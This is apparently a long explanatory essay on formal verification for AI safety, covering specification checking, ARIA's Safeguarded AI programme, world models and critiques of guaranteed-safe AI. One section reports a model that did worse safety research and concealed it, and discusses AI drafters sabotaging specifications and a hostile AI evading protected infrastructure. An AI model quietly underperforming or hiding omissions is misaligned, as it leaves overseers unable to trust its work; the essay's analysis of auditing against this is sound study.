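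Lahiri proposes a way to score a specification before anyone writes the program. Take some inputs with their correct outputs and confirm that the specification accepts them. Then alter the outputs and count how many of the altered ones it rejects. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the correct output is 1, 3, 3, and all three drafts of the sorting specification accept it. They differ on the altered outputs:

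| Altered output | "In order" | "In order, with the same values" | "In order, with each value equally often" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 3 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 1, 3, 4 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 3, 1 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Share rejected | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

This method has caught errors that experts missed. Reviewers had labelled one AI-written specification "strong". It was for finding the elements that two lists share, but an empty list always satisfied it. However, the score is only as good as the examples, and the alterations have to resemble mistakes that people or AI systems really make. Altering outputs also would not reveal a problem like the 77-year running time.

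Examples can also clarify what the user meant. "Remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4" could call for the output 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Lahiri and his colleagues built a tool, TiCoder, that generates several candidate programs, searches for inputs on which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with the tool and 40 per cent without it. The effect is large, but the study was small and used short problems where people can tell at a glance whether an output is right.

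Other checks need less of the user's time. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, 2026) describes a system that tests draft specifications on random inputs. Sosso and colleagues mention that such testing flagged 18 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications. Their own agents found 80 faulty ones, mostly by drafting a version of each specification and explaining how the two differed.

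Proof attempts helped less than the seL4 experience might suggest, exposing only about half of the faulty specifications in CLEVER. In 34 cases, Claude proved a program correct against a faulty specification. Specifications that require too little are easy to miss because they make the proof easier, whereas those that require too much make it fail, which prompts someone to investigate.

Amster and colleagues use AI to translate the specification back into plain English. The translating model isn't given the original requirement, so it can't be influenced by what the specification ought to say. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the translation showed that the specification removed the last one instead. A program could have passed verification against that specification without anyone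 noticing the error.

On specifications in the language Dafny, this method caught 94.5 per cent of the faulty ones and accepted 91.7 per cent of the sound ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 specifications were faulty, it would catch about 47 of them and wrongly flag about 79 sound ones. A reviewer who read only the flagged specifications would read about 126 instead of 1,000, but would miss about three faulty ones. Real drafts would probably be harder to check, because most faults in this benchmark are deliberate edits, such as a changed number or a negation, and every specification comes with a written requirement to compare it with. In Verus-SpecGym, AI judges missed 26 per cent of the failures that tests caught.

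### Does this only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks that many papers on formal methods claim too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he distinguishes four levels: properties, which should always or never be true; specifications, which describe what the system does; implementations, which do it; and reality. He sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between these levels, and a proof closes only the gap between specification and implementation.

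He objects that guaranteed safe AI leaves the safety problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", since people still have to be convinced that the world model matches the world. He would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing their worries and arguing directly about why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

But moving a problem is useful if the problem gets smaller. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes this case with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof is far too long for most people to check but whose statement is short. Comparing the formal statement with the informal one is much less work than checking the proof. In the Claude agents' version, a person has to check one line instead of 13 million. The seL4 specification was also shorter than the code, but by a far smaller factor, so the problem shrank much less. For Tegmark and Omohundro's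 DNA synthesiser, the problem grows. Hatfield-Dodds reckons that proving a sequence safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. His objection is therefore strong for that machine but weak for a sorting program, and he broadly favours using AI to write verified software.

AI can also do some of the threat modelling. When Ma and colleagues built SWE-Proof, they had AI auditors attack each specification by writing a wrong program that still met it. A reviewer can judge a concrete program like this much more easily than a page of logic. With tests and back-translations too, a reviewer who can't read Lean could still find many mistakes.

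*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also replies that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can challenge them. The same specification can also be reused for successive AI systems, which spreads out the work of writing it.

These replies are fairly convincing about the gap between property and specification, but most of the checks start from a requirement that somebody has already stated. In the tank example, nobody had thought of the street that floods when the valve closes. An AI that has read about sewers might well mention it, though the omissions in SWE-Proof are a reason not to count on that.

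### Who audits the specifications

ARIA likewise argues in its 2026 thesis that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that these are what people most need to understand. Part of Safeguarded AI's tooling strand therefore deals with how people and AI can work on them together.

ARIA wants authoring tools that let a team move between plain language, diagrams and formal text. Elicitation tools would help people say what they need, even if they have never put it into words or several organisations each know only part of it. In the clinic, such a tool might show a nurse two patients with equal urgency scores and ask who should go first. Auditing tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. ARIA also wants reviewers to be able to trace who or what made each choice and see where their attention matters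 most.

If all this works, a small team could steer and audit a much larger fleet of agents. But auditing specifications is hard even for short functions. The CLEVER annotators spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, and half of those they approved were arguably wrong. A team that audits a specification for a power grid will need much better help than they had, and most of it will have to come from AI.

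### Can people trust the AI that drafts?

The drafting AI could also do poor work without disclosing it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research and had not disclosed this.

An AI model may draft specifications well for a storm-water tank. But the gatekeeper plan needs specifications meant to restrain AI systems, and writing those is itself a kind of safety research.

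Poor work is also easier to hide in a specification than in a proof. The checker rejects a proof that an agent has given up on, but a specification that leaves out three requirements still compiles and makes the proof easier. More than 40% of the drafts in SWE-Proof left something out, so another omission would hardly look suspicious.

The obvious defence is to have several different models draft and audit the same specification. The CLEVER rerun is somewhat encouraging. Claude had found 81 entries with faulty specifications or helper definitions, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, from two other companies, together flagged 77 of them, so they would have reported most of the faults even if Claude had not.

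How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If three auditors each miss 12 per cent of faults independently, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.12³, or about 2 in 1,000. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of faults, they all miss at least 50 in 1,000, and a fourth auditor with the same blind spot would miss those too. Models that learned from much the same text may well share blind spots. Agreement among them is better evidence against sabotage by one model than against all of them having missed a requirement.

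ARIA acknowledges the difficulty. It assumes that AI can speed up formal work without people trusting it blindly, but the size of the speedup still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. ARIA is therefore monitoring whether it can keep assuming that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. It doesn't need this assumption for proofs, because the checker can verify them.

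### Deciding what to demand

Suppose the drafting AI is honest and excellent, and the town asks it for a specification of the tank's controller that takes the street into account. One setting gives each of ten homes beside the tank a 1 per cent chance of flooding in a given year. Another gives each of four homes up the street a 2 per cent chance. The first setting floods an average of 0.1 homes a year, and the second floods 0.08.

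A specification that limits the average to 0.09 homes allows only the setting that puts the street at risk, while one that limits each household's risk to 1.5 per cent allows only the other setting. AI could quickly draft both and prove that a controller meets either one. The residents would still disagree about which to adopt, and no test or proof could settle that disagreement.

The specification in ARIA's original thesis contained several choices of this kind, such as the limit of 1 in 10,000 and the rule that harm prevented doesn't offset harm caused. Both are defensible, but so are some alternatives.

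ARIA's tooling strand also covers research on how to make such choices. ARIA wants processes in which the people affected deliberate over acceptable risk, and mathematical bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when those are only partly known. One standard method, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the option that maximises the product of the sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement. The result therefore depends on what would happen without an agreement, which the two groups of residents may also dispute. ARIA hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", but this standard does not specify who counts as affected or how long they have to reflect.

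Formal specifications do have one political advantage, which is that people can challenge them once they are published. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* contrasts them with the instructions that companies give their models, which the public often can't see. A resident can object at a council meeting to a published limit of 1.5 per cent per household. AI could explain the limit in plain words and show which homes would flood under each alternative, which should make the argument better informed.

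Supporters of formal methods also disagree about how much to specify. Miranda suspects that even love could be formalised in a rich enough language, but doubts that people can outsource knowing what they want. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* dismisses as a straw man the idea of capturing alignment in a specification and proving the AI correct. It focuses on programs, where a specification is just a formula in an agreed logic. That approach requires few of the decisions above, while the gatekeeper plan requires nearly all of them because its example specification mentions harm to people.

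AI has made only the drafting of specifications easy, and so far only for fairly small pieces of software whose requirements someone has spelled out. By CLEVER's figures, a specification takes 25 minutes to write and 15 to review. If AI does the writing and people still spend 15 minutes on review, the human time falls from 40 minutes to 15, a factor of 2.7. AI can shorten the review too, but 15 minutes was evidently already too little. People also still have to choose the requirements, such as who goes first at the clinic.

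## Whether AI can make world models cheap

Suppose the town agrees that no household should face more than a 1.5 per cent chance of flooding in any year. Someone still has to calculate that chance for each way of running the valve, which requires a world model. The third premise of the bet is that AI will let people build such models with little effort. AI can already write much of a model, but it is much less clear that it can work out what the model should include or supply the measurements.

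### Why an accurate forecast is not enough

Many AI systems already contain what developers call a world model, a learned representation that predicts what will happen next. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that these models do not yet give safety engineers what they need. A car's predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer has to know how the risk changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, and when the car has left the conditions in which it was shown to be safe.

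An accurate forecast can be dangerous. At an imaginary shipping company, one in ten vaccine shipments runs into trouble, and planners send all of those by express. Of the express shipments, 6 per cent spoil, but 20 per cent would have spoiled without the faster service. Of the other shipments, 2 per cent spoil. A model trained on the company's records correctly predicts that express shipments spoil three times as often as the rest, but this holds only while the planners decide which shipments go by express. If an AI controller takes the prediction to mean that express delivery causes spoilage, it will stop using it, and total spoilage will rise from 2.4 to 3.8 per cent.

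So a safety-grade model has to represent causes, and enough of them. In its first thesis, ARIA wanted models to cover all the causal pathways by which an AI system doing a given task might cause harm. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* gives an example from power grids, in which a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds cut renewable output, a combination nobody had tested. A proof covers this combination automatically if the model includes heat damage to transformers and the possibility of clouds on the same day. If the model has transformers failing at a fixed rate in all weather, the proof misses the problem too.

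Finally, people have to be able to read the model. ARIA treats the model as the "root of trust" for the whole certificate, so teams of people must audit it. A neural network that predicts the grid perfectly would fail this requirement, because an auditor could not check whether it leaves out the link between heat and transformers.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

A refrigerated lorry has two cooling units, and records show that each fails on 1 trip in 100. If the failures are independent, both units fail on 1 trip in 10,000. But the units might share a power supply, and in the worst case they always fail together, on 1 trip in 100. The separate failure rates aren't enough to determine how often both units fail.

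A modeller can handle this in two ways. The Bayesian approach is to put probabilities on the possibilities, say 90 per cent on independence and 10 per cent on the worst case, which gives an average of about 1 in 900. This is reasonable if there is some basis for the 90 per cent. The alternative is to assign no probabilities and require the guarantee to hold for every value in the range, in which case the only safe figure is 1 in 100. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities Knightian uncertainty. ARIA wants its models to express both kinds of uncertainty, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities.

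The choice greatly affects how much data a model needs. To show directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that double failures happen on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, the company needs about 30,000 trips without one. At ten trips a day, that takes eight years. With a model, the company can estimate each unit's failure rate from perhaps 3,000 trips and multiply the two rates, which takes less than a year. But multiplying assumes that the failures are independent, and checking that from trip records alone would take most of the eight years. Inspecting the wiring would be quicker, and an AI could suggest it, but somebody would have to open the lorry to do it.

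Representing both chance and ignorance in one language is mathematically awkward. Suppose a dispatcher tosses a coin to choose which of two roads a lorry takes, and one of the roads is blocked. If the blockage was there before the toss, the lorry meets it with probability 1/2, whichever road is blocked. If the blockage can depend on the toss, the lorry always meets it in the worst case. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the model resolves chance or ignorance first, so software can't freely rearrange steps that look unrelated. Researchers at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked whether a different formulation could remove this dependence on order.

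### Why ARIA wants one language for many models

A grid engineer describes voltages with differential equations, while an epidemiologist may prefer a Markov process, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and chance. Each language suits its field, but harm can pass from one field to another. A lockdown, for example, changes when people use electricity. If the epidemic model and the grid model can't exchange information, neither will show a blackout that the lockdown causes.

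ARIA therefore funds research on a common foundation in which specialists can express their own languages and connect the results. It doesn't want to pick one existing language, since that would limit which systems anyone could model later. It hopes to build the foundation on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine while ignoring most of what they are made of. Category theorists treat circuits, flow charts and the syntax trees of programs as diagrams of objects that relate to each other under certain rules, so a foundation built on those rules could represent all of them.

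The hope is that combining models will also combine their proofs. Suppose a lorry delivers vaccine at 7°C or less whenever the air outside is below 35°C, and a warehouse warms whatever it receives by at most 1°C. Then the vaccine stays at or below 8°C in that weather. If the company buys a different lorry, only the lorry's proof needs redoing.

This is harder when the parts depend on each other. The warehouse needs the grid for its cooling, and on a hot day all the warehouses together may overload the grid. A proof about the warehouse would assume that the grid stays up, and a proof about the grid would assume that the warehouses behave, so neither assumption has independent support. Another question from the 2023 workshop was whether one can build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts. Two researchers in the programme, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, have since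 worked on this question for Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. As of August 2026, it marked 15 as active and 7 as closed. The work follows the example of Edgar Codd's 1970 relational theory, which became the basis for the database language SQL.

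The comparison supports the sceptics in one respect. A database language was useful because companies had data to put in it. A better modelling language gives experts a way to record what they know about lorries and warehouses, and it may catch contradictions between their accounts, but nobody can use it to find out whether two cooling units share a power supply. AI may also reduce the need for a common language by translating between existing ones whenever two models have to be combined. Someone would then have to prove each translation faithful, but AI now does that sort of work well.

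### What AI can draft

Text is the easiest material for AI to turn into a world model. A planning model lists the available actions, when each is possible and what each one changes. An ordinary search program can then look for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. If a company's handbook says that a batch "may wait unrefrigerated at a depot for up to four hours", a language model can turn this into a formal rule in seconds. But it is unclear whether the limit applies to each depot or to the whole journey. On a route with three depots, the first reading allows 12 hours without refrigeration and the second allows 4. The search program will find routes with either version. Some of the CLEVER descriptions were ambiguous in the same way, but a wrong guess there only lowered the model's score.

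AI can also write a simulator as ordinary code, and length is no longer much of an obstacle. ARIA cites a test by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. Epoch AI estimated that the same work would take 2 to 17 weeks of human effort. A useful simulator of a supply chain could well be shorter than the toolkit. But anyone can check a reimplemented program by comparing its outputs with those of the original, which isn't possible for a supply chain simulator because there is no original program.

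This is also why the more encouraging results on AI-written models, such as the benchmark that *Specula* cites, concern software. The agents there had to describe code, which an agent can read in full and run as often as needed.

Models can also come from measurements, and a system can perform well even when its model is wrong. In the Indiana house, the heat pump's model had the effect of sunshine backwards, but an owner who judged the model by the electricity bill would have been satisfied.

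In its first thesis, ARIA planned to fine-tune AI for all these jobs, as well as for cleaning data and conjecturing equations. It later dropped the plan, partly because Dalrymple expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without special funding, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). HASH, a software company that works on the programme for ARIA, has kept investing in machine-learned world models because it thinks the question still matters. Dalrymple's expectation looks reasonable for drafting, given how fast agents have improved at related work. But it doesn't address where the content of the models will come from, and HASH has more experience of that than most.

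### What the supply-chain team found

HASH, one of ARIA's first application teams, spent 2025 studying medicine supply chains and held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes the results.

The team had a good idea of what a model should contain. In a post for the research lab Ink & Switch, HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, considers a delayed vaccine shipment whose container is warming. The model might track the batch's location, temperature history and remaining shelf life, the weather, how long each route tends to take, demand at the destination and any replacement stock. The controller could let the shipment continue, hold it in cold storage, reroute it or send other stock. One rule would forbid the controller to deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment.

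HASH builds these models as Petri nets, in which events move tokens between places. For example, a token for a batch can move from "lorry" to "warehouse" only if there is also a token for a free loading bay. In the version HASH uses, a token can carry quantities that change continuously and partly at random, such as the batch's temperature. Vilkinsons writes that this version is expressive enough for almost all cyber-physical systems. If so, HASH could start without waiting for category theory.

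Filling in the models was harder. HASH found that access to usable data was the most consistent barrier. Some factory machines store their records only locally, and some companies would need new sensors. Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share their data. Much of the remaining information was known only to staff. Planners know that a forecast is biased in certain markets, or that a parameter in the planning software doesn't match what happens on the factory floor, and they correct for it by hand. An AI that read only the software's records would learn the wrong parameter and not the reason planners correct for it.

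Companies' drawings of their own processes were not much help either. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), Vilkinsons says that a supply chain that looks like 10 steps may have 50 steps and 20 branches. If each branch were an independent yes-or-no choice, there would be more than a million paths. His colleague Ciaran Morinan adds that people on the programme sometimes took a while to discover that they meant completely different things by "model" and "specification".

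AI can reduce some of this work. It can read audit reports and correspondence that nobody has time to read, and it could interview planners and show them the consequences of what they said. But planners would still have to make time for the interviews, and suppliers would have to agree to share their records. HASH generated realistic artificial data so that it could build prototypes without planners' time or suppliers' records, but it acknowledges that validating a prototype for a particular customer still requires that customer's real data.

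HASH expects companies to reach automated decisions only after they combine their data, write down how they decide things, and then add monitoring, predictions and recommendations that a person approves. The pilots began in 2026, so the findings to date come from people describing their work, and no controller has yet tested a model by acting on it. Still, the knowledge turned out to be scarce even in an industry with detailed records, strict rules and a strong financial motive.

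### Can a model ever be good enough?

In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Most of his reasons concern world models. Nora Ammann answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), and Omohundro replied to him directly.

Dickson begins with the gap between a model and the world. Engineers used formal methods to check part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check covered every permitted input, but it left out the landing itself and would not have caught a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of such missions have failed, so perfect software would reduce the risk of failure only from about 50 to 40 per cent.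 He also notes that companies have spent heavily on making autonomous cars safe and have good reason to want a proof that their cars won't crash, but no car has such a proof.

Ammann replies that a model can be cautious instead of exact, like a model of the tank that assumes more rain than ever falls. Omohundro replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary machines because they can design ones that are easy to verify, as chip designers already do by following rules that keep the physics simple.

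He goes further and says that physicists have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. One commenter objected that this doesn't help much, because the approximations engineers use are specific to each problem and rest on experiments. Nobody predicts how water freezes under pressure from quantum field theory alone. The commenter added that engineers overbuild systems to dampen effects they can't model. That seems right, but overbuilding is also a form of Ammann's caution, and it works well for bridges. It works less well for a car in traffic, where a fully cautious model assumes that every other driver swerves at once, so the car is safe only if it doesn't move.

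Dickson also objects that the threats people worry about most involve biology and society, which are too complicated to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much simulation, even if human cells were as simple and never interacted. Misinformation may be harder to model, because a chatbot's developers can't know where a reader will repost an answer, and a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

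For DNA, Omohundro proposes avoiding the simulation by having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences. The proof would then only have to show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. This is extremely cautious, since it treats every unlisted sequence as deadly, but it means the world model has to cover only the synthesiser and the mechanism that restricts it, not a human body. The board still has to judge the biology of each new sequence, and researchers who want one have to wait, but a synthesiser is useful even with that delay. The same approach fails for misinformation, because a chatbot that could give only pre-approved answers would be of little use.

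ARIA has partly accepted this objection. In her 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann aims to make scientific models in fields such as epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics easier to audit and combine, and expressly does not aim for certified autonomous control there. She suggests that verification in these fields may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct.

A world model also needs initial conditions. Even a perfect theory of the body can't predict what a particular body will do until someone measures its state. In 2024, a team at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions the problem in a footnote and proposes to infer the missing facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.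 Dickson replies that collecting such data is often the most difficult and expensive part of the job, and HASH's experience suggests that this is true even for warehouses.

How much this matters depends on whether errors shrink or grow over time. In a cold store whose controller halves any deviation from the target temperature every hour, an initial uncertainty of 1°C shrinks to about a thousandth of a degree after ten hours, so a cautious model rules out almost as much as an exact one. In a system where errors double every hour, an uncertainty of a hundredth of a degree grows to more than 10°C in the same time, and the cautious model soon allows nearly everything. Omohundro's advice to design for verification is good here because designers can often build a system in which errors shrink, though they can't redesign the brain or the weather.

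Dickson also doubts that AI will help modellers enough in time. He grants that it will help with proofs. But experts have already put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping, and he doesn't see why adding many more expert-level minds would suddenly be enough. If modelling takes superintelligence, the help would come too late. Omohundro expected AI provers to reach the level of human PhDs by 2026 and thought this would make many safety applications possible. He was right about the provers. On modelling, Dickson probably underestimated how much of the work is reading, writing and calculating, which agents can now do in enormous quantities. His case is stronger for the parts that involve scanning tissue or waiting for lorries to break down.

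His last objection is that a proof about a machine is useful only to someone who knows it describes the machine they are using. A buyer can't tell from a certificate whether the factory added a back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't see what is running. Omohundro would address this with tamper-proof hardware, and his and Tegmark's proposal already has to deal with hidden components. ARIA lists the problem as open. It is looking at cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a system beyond the claim being proved, and at supply-chain security methods, but says both need adapting.

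### Starting with the domains that are easiest to model

ARIA knew from the start that some domains would be out of reach, and its first thesis set out seven criteria for early applications. The table applies these criteria to balancing an electricity grid, which was one of ARIA's examples, and to defending society against a hostile AI, which was the programme's eventual purpose.

| Criterion | Balancing a grid | Defence against a hostile AI |
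|---|---|---|
| Problems range from trivial to very large | Yes | Partly; a weak attacker may be a poor guide to a strong one |
| Scientists understand the domain and can measure it | Mostly | For software, largely; for new pathogens or persuasion, no |
| Small errors in the starting data don't swamp the forecast | Mostly | No; an attacker looks for small changes with large effects |
| Lack of trust is holding back automation | Yes | Yes |
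| No hidden bias in the data, or a plan for it | Probably | Doubtful; an attacker may plant false data |
| Benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year | Yes | Yes |
| An existing method to compare with | Yes | For ordinary cyberattacks only |

The criteria are sensible for a first demonstration. They also exclude most of what Dickson considers difficult, so a success would be weak evidence against him. ARIA wanted the remaining difficulty to be that "there's just a lot of moving parts", which is the difficulty that AI is best placed to remove. (Its list of possible areas was less strict than the criteria. It included weather prediction, where small errors grow quickly, and the planning of research and development, where nobody knows in advance what the researchers will find.)

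The hope in the thesis was that a demonstration in one narrow domain would help persuade scientists that the approach works, and that the same methods would later protect society from rogue AI. Some of a team's work on the grid would carry over, since the modelling language, the proof checker and the tools for auditors would work just as well on another problem. A grid with verified control software would also be harder to attack.

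Probabilities estimated from accidents would not apply to attacks. If accident records give a cautious estimate that each of two cooling units fails on 1 trip in 100, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both by accident is 1 in 10,000. An attacker who wants the vaccine to spoil will disable both, which makes the chance close to 1. A guarantee that holds for every possibility in a set covers an attacker only if the modeller included the attacker's options in the set. Someone who has spent years modelling equipment failures has little practice at identifying those options, and an attacker more intelligent than the modeller will have some that the modeller never thought of.

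What must be modeled also depends on what the defenders want to prove. Proving that a water plant's software resists attack requires a model of the plant's computers and the ways an attacker could get in, while proving that an AI system will harm nothing requires a model of everything it could harm. A commenter on Dickson's article gave an example involving only software, which was to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests. The proof would have to include that server and every other system the program might reach. The commenter knew of no technique that could do this and expected biology to be far harder.

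Omohundro says he focuses on the smaller task of protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. World models look easiest to make there, because the defenders own the system, can take it apart and can rebuild it to be simpler. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could work around protected infrastructure by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this problem is potentially huge. He suggested networks of sensors that provably report nothing except signs of such activity, but said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.

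## When automation was expected, and how ARIA changed course

In 2026, ARIA turned to something close to Omohundro's smaller task, protecting infrastructure against AI attacks, partly because AI had improved faster than its plans assumed. Supporters of formal guarantees had been predicting for years when AI would take over the formal work. Their forecasts about proofs have mostly come true, some of them early. Their record on specifications is mixed, and they have had little success so far with world models.

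### What people predicted

davidad published the Open Agency Architecture in December 2022. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from 2026, he recalls saying that the plan would take 5 to 10 years, so until some point between 2027 and 2032. Many people thought this was crazy. Connor Leahy, who also works on AI safety, expected 30 to 60 years.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* contains a roadmap from April 2023 that assumes everything goes as fast as possible. In the third quarter of that year, researchers would train a language model to write models in PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance, and build a toy version of the approach inside a Super Mario game. AI companies would start their own projects by the end of 2023 and formally agree to invest more in late 2024 or 2025. By 2029 an international consortium would be building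 the architecture.

A reviewer revisited this roadmap about two years later. By then, language models could more or less write PRISM models, and the reviewer expected the rest of that problem to be solved without special effort. Nobody had built the Super Mario prototype. The reviewer counted the companies' agreement as nearly achieved, because Dalrymple had won ARIA funding and well-known researchers had put their names to the plan. That seems generous, since the roadmap called for AI companies to commit to spending more, and neither the public grant nor the researchers' support was such a commitment.

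Omohundro's forecasts, which were about AI's abilities, were more accurate. He had expected provers at the level of human PhDs by 2026. In early 2025 he added that AI theorem proving, autoformalisation and the synthesis of verified software and hardware would soon be powerful and widely available. He was right about theorem proving and largely right about software, but hardware is further behind. ARIA notes in its call for cybersecurity proposals that a processor's instruction set is typically described only in prose, over hundreds of pages, and that ambiguities come to light when two manufacturers interpret the description differently.

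The same call cites a 2025 prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI will make formal verification go mainstream. This is a forecast about what companies will do, so it could be wrong even if the technology works. In mid-2026, Ammann wrote in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that formal methods were still a specialist's tool and not yet an industry standard.

Josef Urban made the boldest near-term forecast in January 2026. In *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026), he thought it quite possible that AI would formalise most reasonably well-written mathematics textbooks and papers that year, though he allowed that it might run into limits. By April, the system in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) had formalised a complete graduate textbook of more than 500 pages, and the projects on Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups followed.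 AI can evidently do the work, but formalising most textbooks and papers would also require somebody to want each one formalised and pay for it.

A $200-a-month subscription was enough for Urban's experiment, even though he used an almost unknown proof assistant that the language models had seen very little of in training. His result suggests that models don't need millions of examples before they can work in a formal language. This matters for ARIA because it is inventing new modelling languages that no AI has seen, and needing that many examples would be a serious problem.

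Forecasts about proofs for neural networks relied on growth in the size of networks that could be verified. This turned out to be a poor guide, because the main obstacle is the number of state variables in the equipment being controlled. The 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan pointed out that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Anyone who extrapolated that 10,000-fold increase would have expected verified controllers for power grids by now. In 2024, most fully checked certificates still covered equipment with fewer than ten state variables.

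### The forecast for world models

Dalrymple thinks the work on world models is on schedule. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a theory hundreds of pages long would come out in September 2026 and that useful tools for supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and power grids would exist by the end of 2027. The work will remain nearly all theory until those tools exist.

He argues that the models should be manageable because the best scientific theories are short, whereas the best engineering designs, such as GPUs, have billions of components. Even if a very capable AI produced a design and a proof that nobody could follow, both would still rest on scientific assumptions that people could just about read. The model would also only have to support proofs of statements like "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent", rather than forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

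This is a good argument about physics, but it applies less to the problems HASH ran into, because engineers already know the equations for how a container warms up. They didn't know which planning parameters were wrong or what was in the suppliers' records, and no short theory contains that information.

Dalrymple also imagines a large human effort, with many thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing the models with help from AI. In 2023 he expected the whole world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, which cost several billion pounds. If each scientist spent one year on the audit and cost £100,000, 10,000 scientists would cost £1 billion, which is consistent with his 2023 estimate, but 200,000 would cost £20 billion and exceed it.

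The table scores the forecasts on each kind of work as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Proof | Specification | World models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, 2022: the whole architecture between 2027 and 2032 | Early for software, late for learned controllers | Drafting on course for small programs | Mostly theory; tools due at the end of 2027 |
| Roadmap, 2023: AI writes formal models within months, companies commit by 2025 | Not started on time | No separate forecast | Drafting came, though later; no prototype by the 2025 review |
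| Omohundro, by early 2025: strong provers by 2026, verified synthesis soon | Right | Right about drafting | Many safety applications were to follow; few have |
| Kleppmann, 2025: verification goes mainstream | Affordable for many programs, not yet usual | Still holds it back | Not covered |
| Urban, January 2026: most mathematics texts formalised in 2026 | Feasible, but not done for most texts | Easier than usual, since the texts state the theorems | Not covered |

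Hatfield-Dodds also has a monetary bet on a physical forecast about the unpickable lock. The bet's first deadline is the end of December 2026, and his opponent has long expected to lose.

### What time horizons can predict

In November 2025, Dalrymple also forecast that frontier models would gain many of the skills his programme needed without any special funding. In an interview with ARIA, he pointed to METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He didn't base the forecast on a test of formal modelling.

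METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model has a time horizon of eight hours if it completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people eight hours.

METR's time horizons are quite good evidence about proofs, because writing a proof is very like the work METR tests. An agent edits files, runs a program and tries again until the program accepts the result. Extrapolating from time horizons to proofs in November 2025 would have given a good forecast, since agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem nine months later.

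The argument from time horizons is weaker for specifications. The people who wrote CLEVER's specifications spent 25 minutes on each, which is short compared with the tasks current agents can complete, yet about half of the results were arguably wrong. The difficulty was noticing a missing requirement, and a longer time horizon doesn't ensure that a model will notice one. METR can also tell whether a model succeeded, because somebody decided beforehand what would count as success, whereas making that decision is most of the work of writing a specification.

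A time horizon is even less informative about world models, because it measures work, and much of modelling is waiting for data. If the model of the storm-water tank needs four weeks of desk work and a 13-week season of rainfall records, an AI that does all the desk work in a day shortens the project from 17 weeks to a little over 13. METR's trend was therefore a reasonable basis for expecting better drafting and better proofs, but ARIA could infer almost nothing from it about how soon anyone could validate a model of a power grid.

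### What ARIA cancelled

ARIA's applications strand had first focused on the physical world. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Meanwhile, ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, for the machine learning strand.

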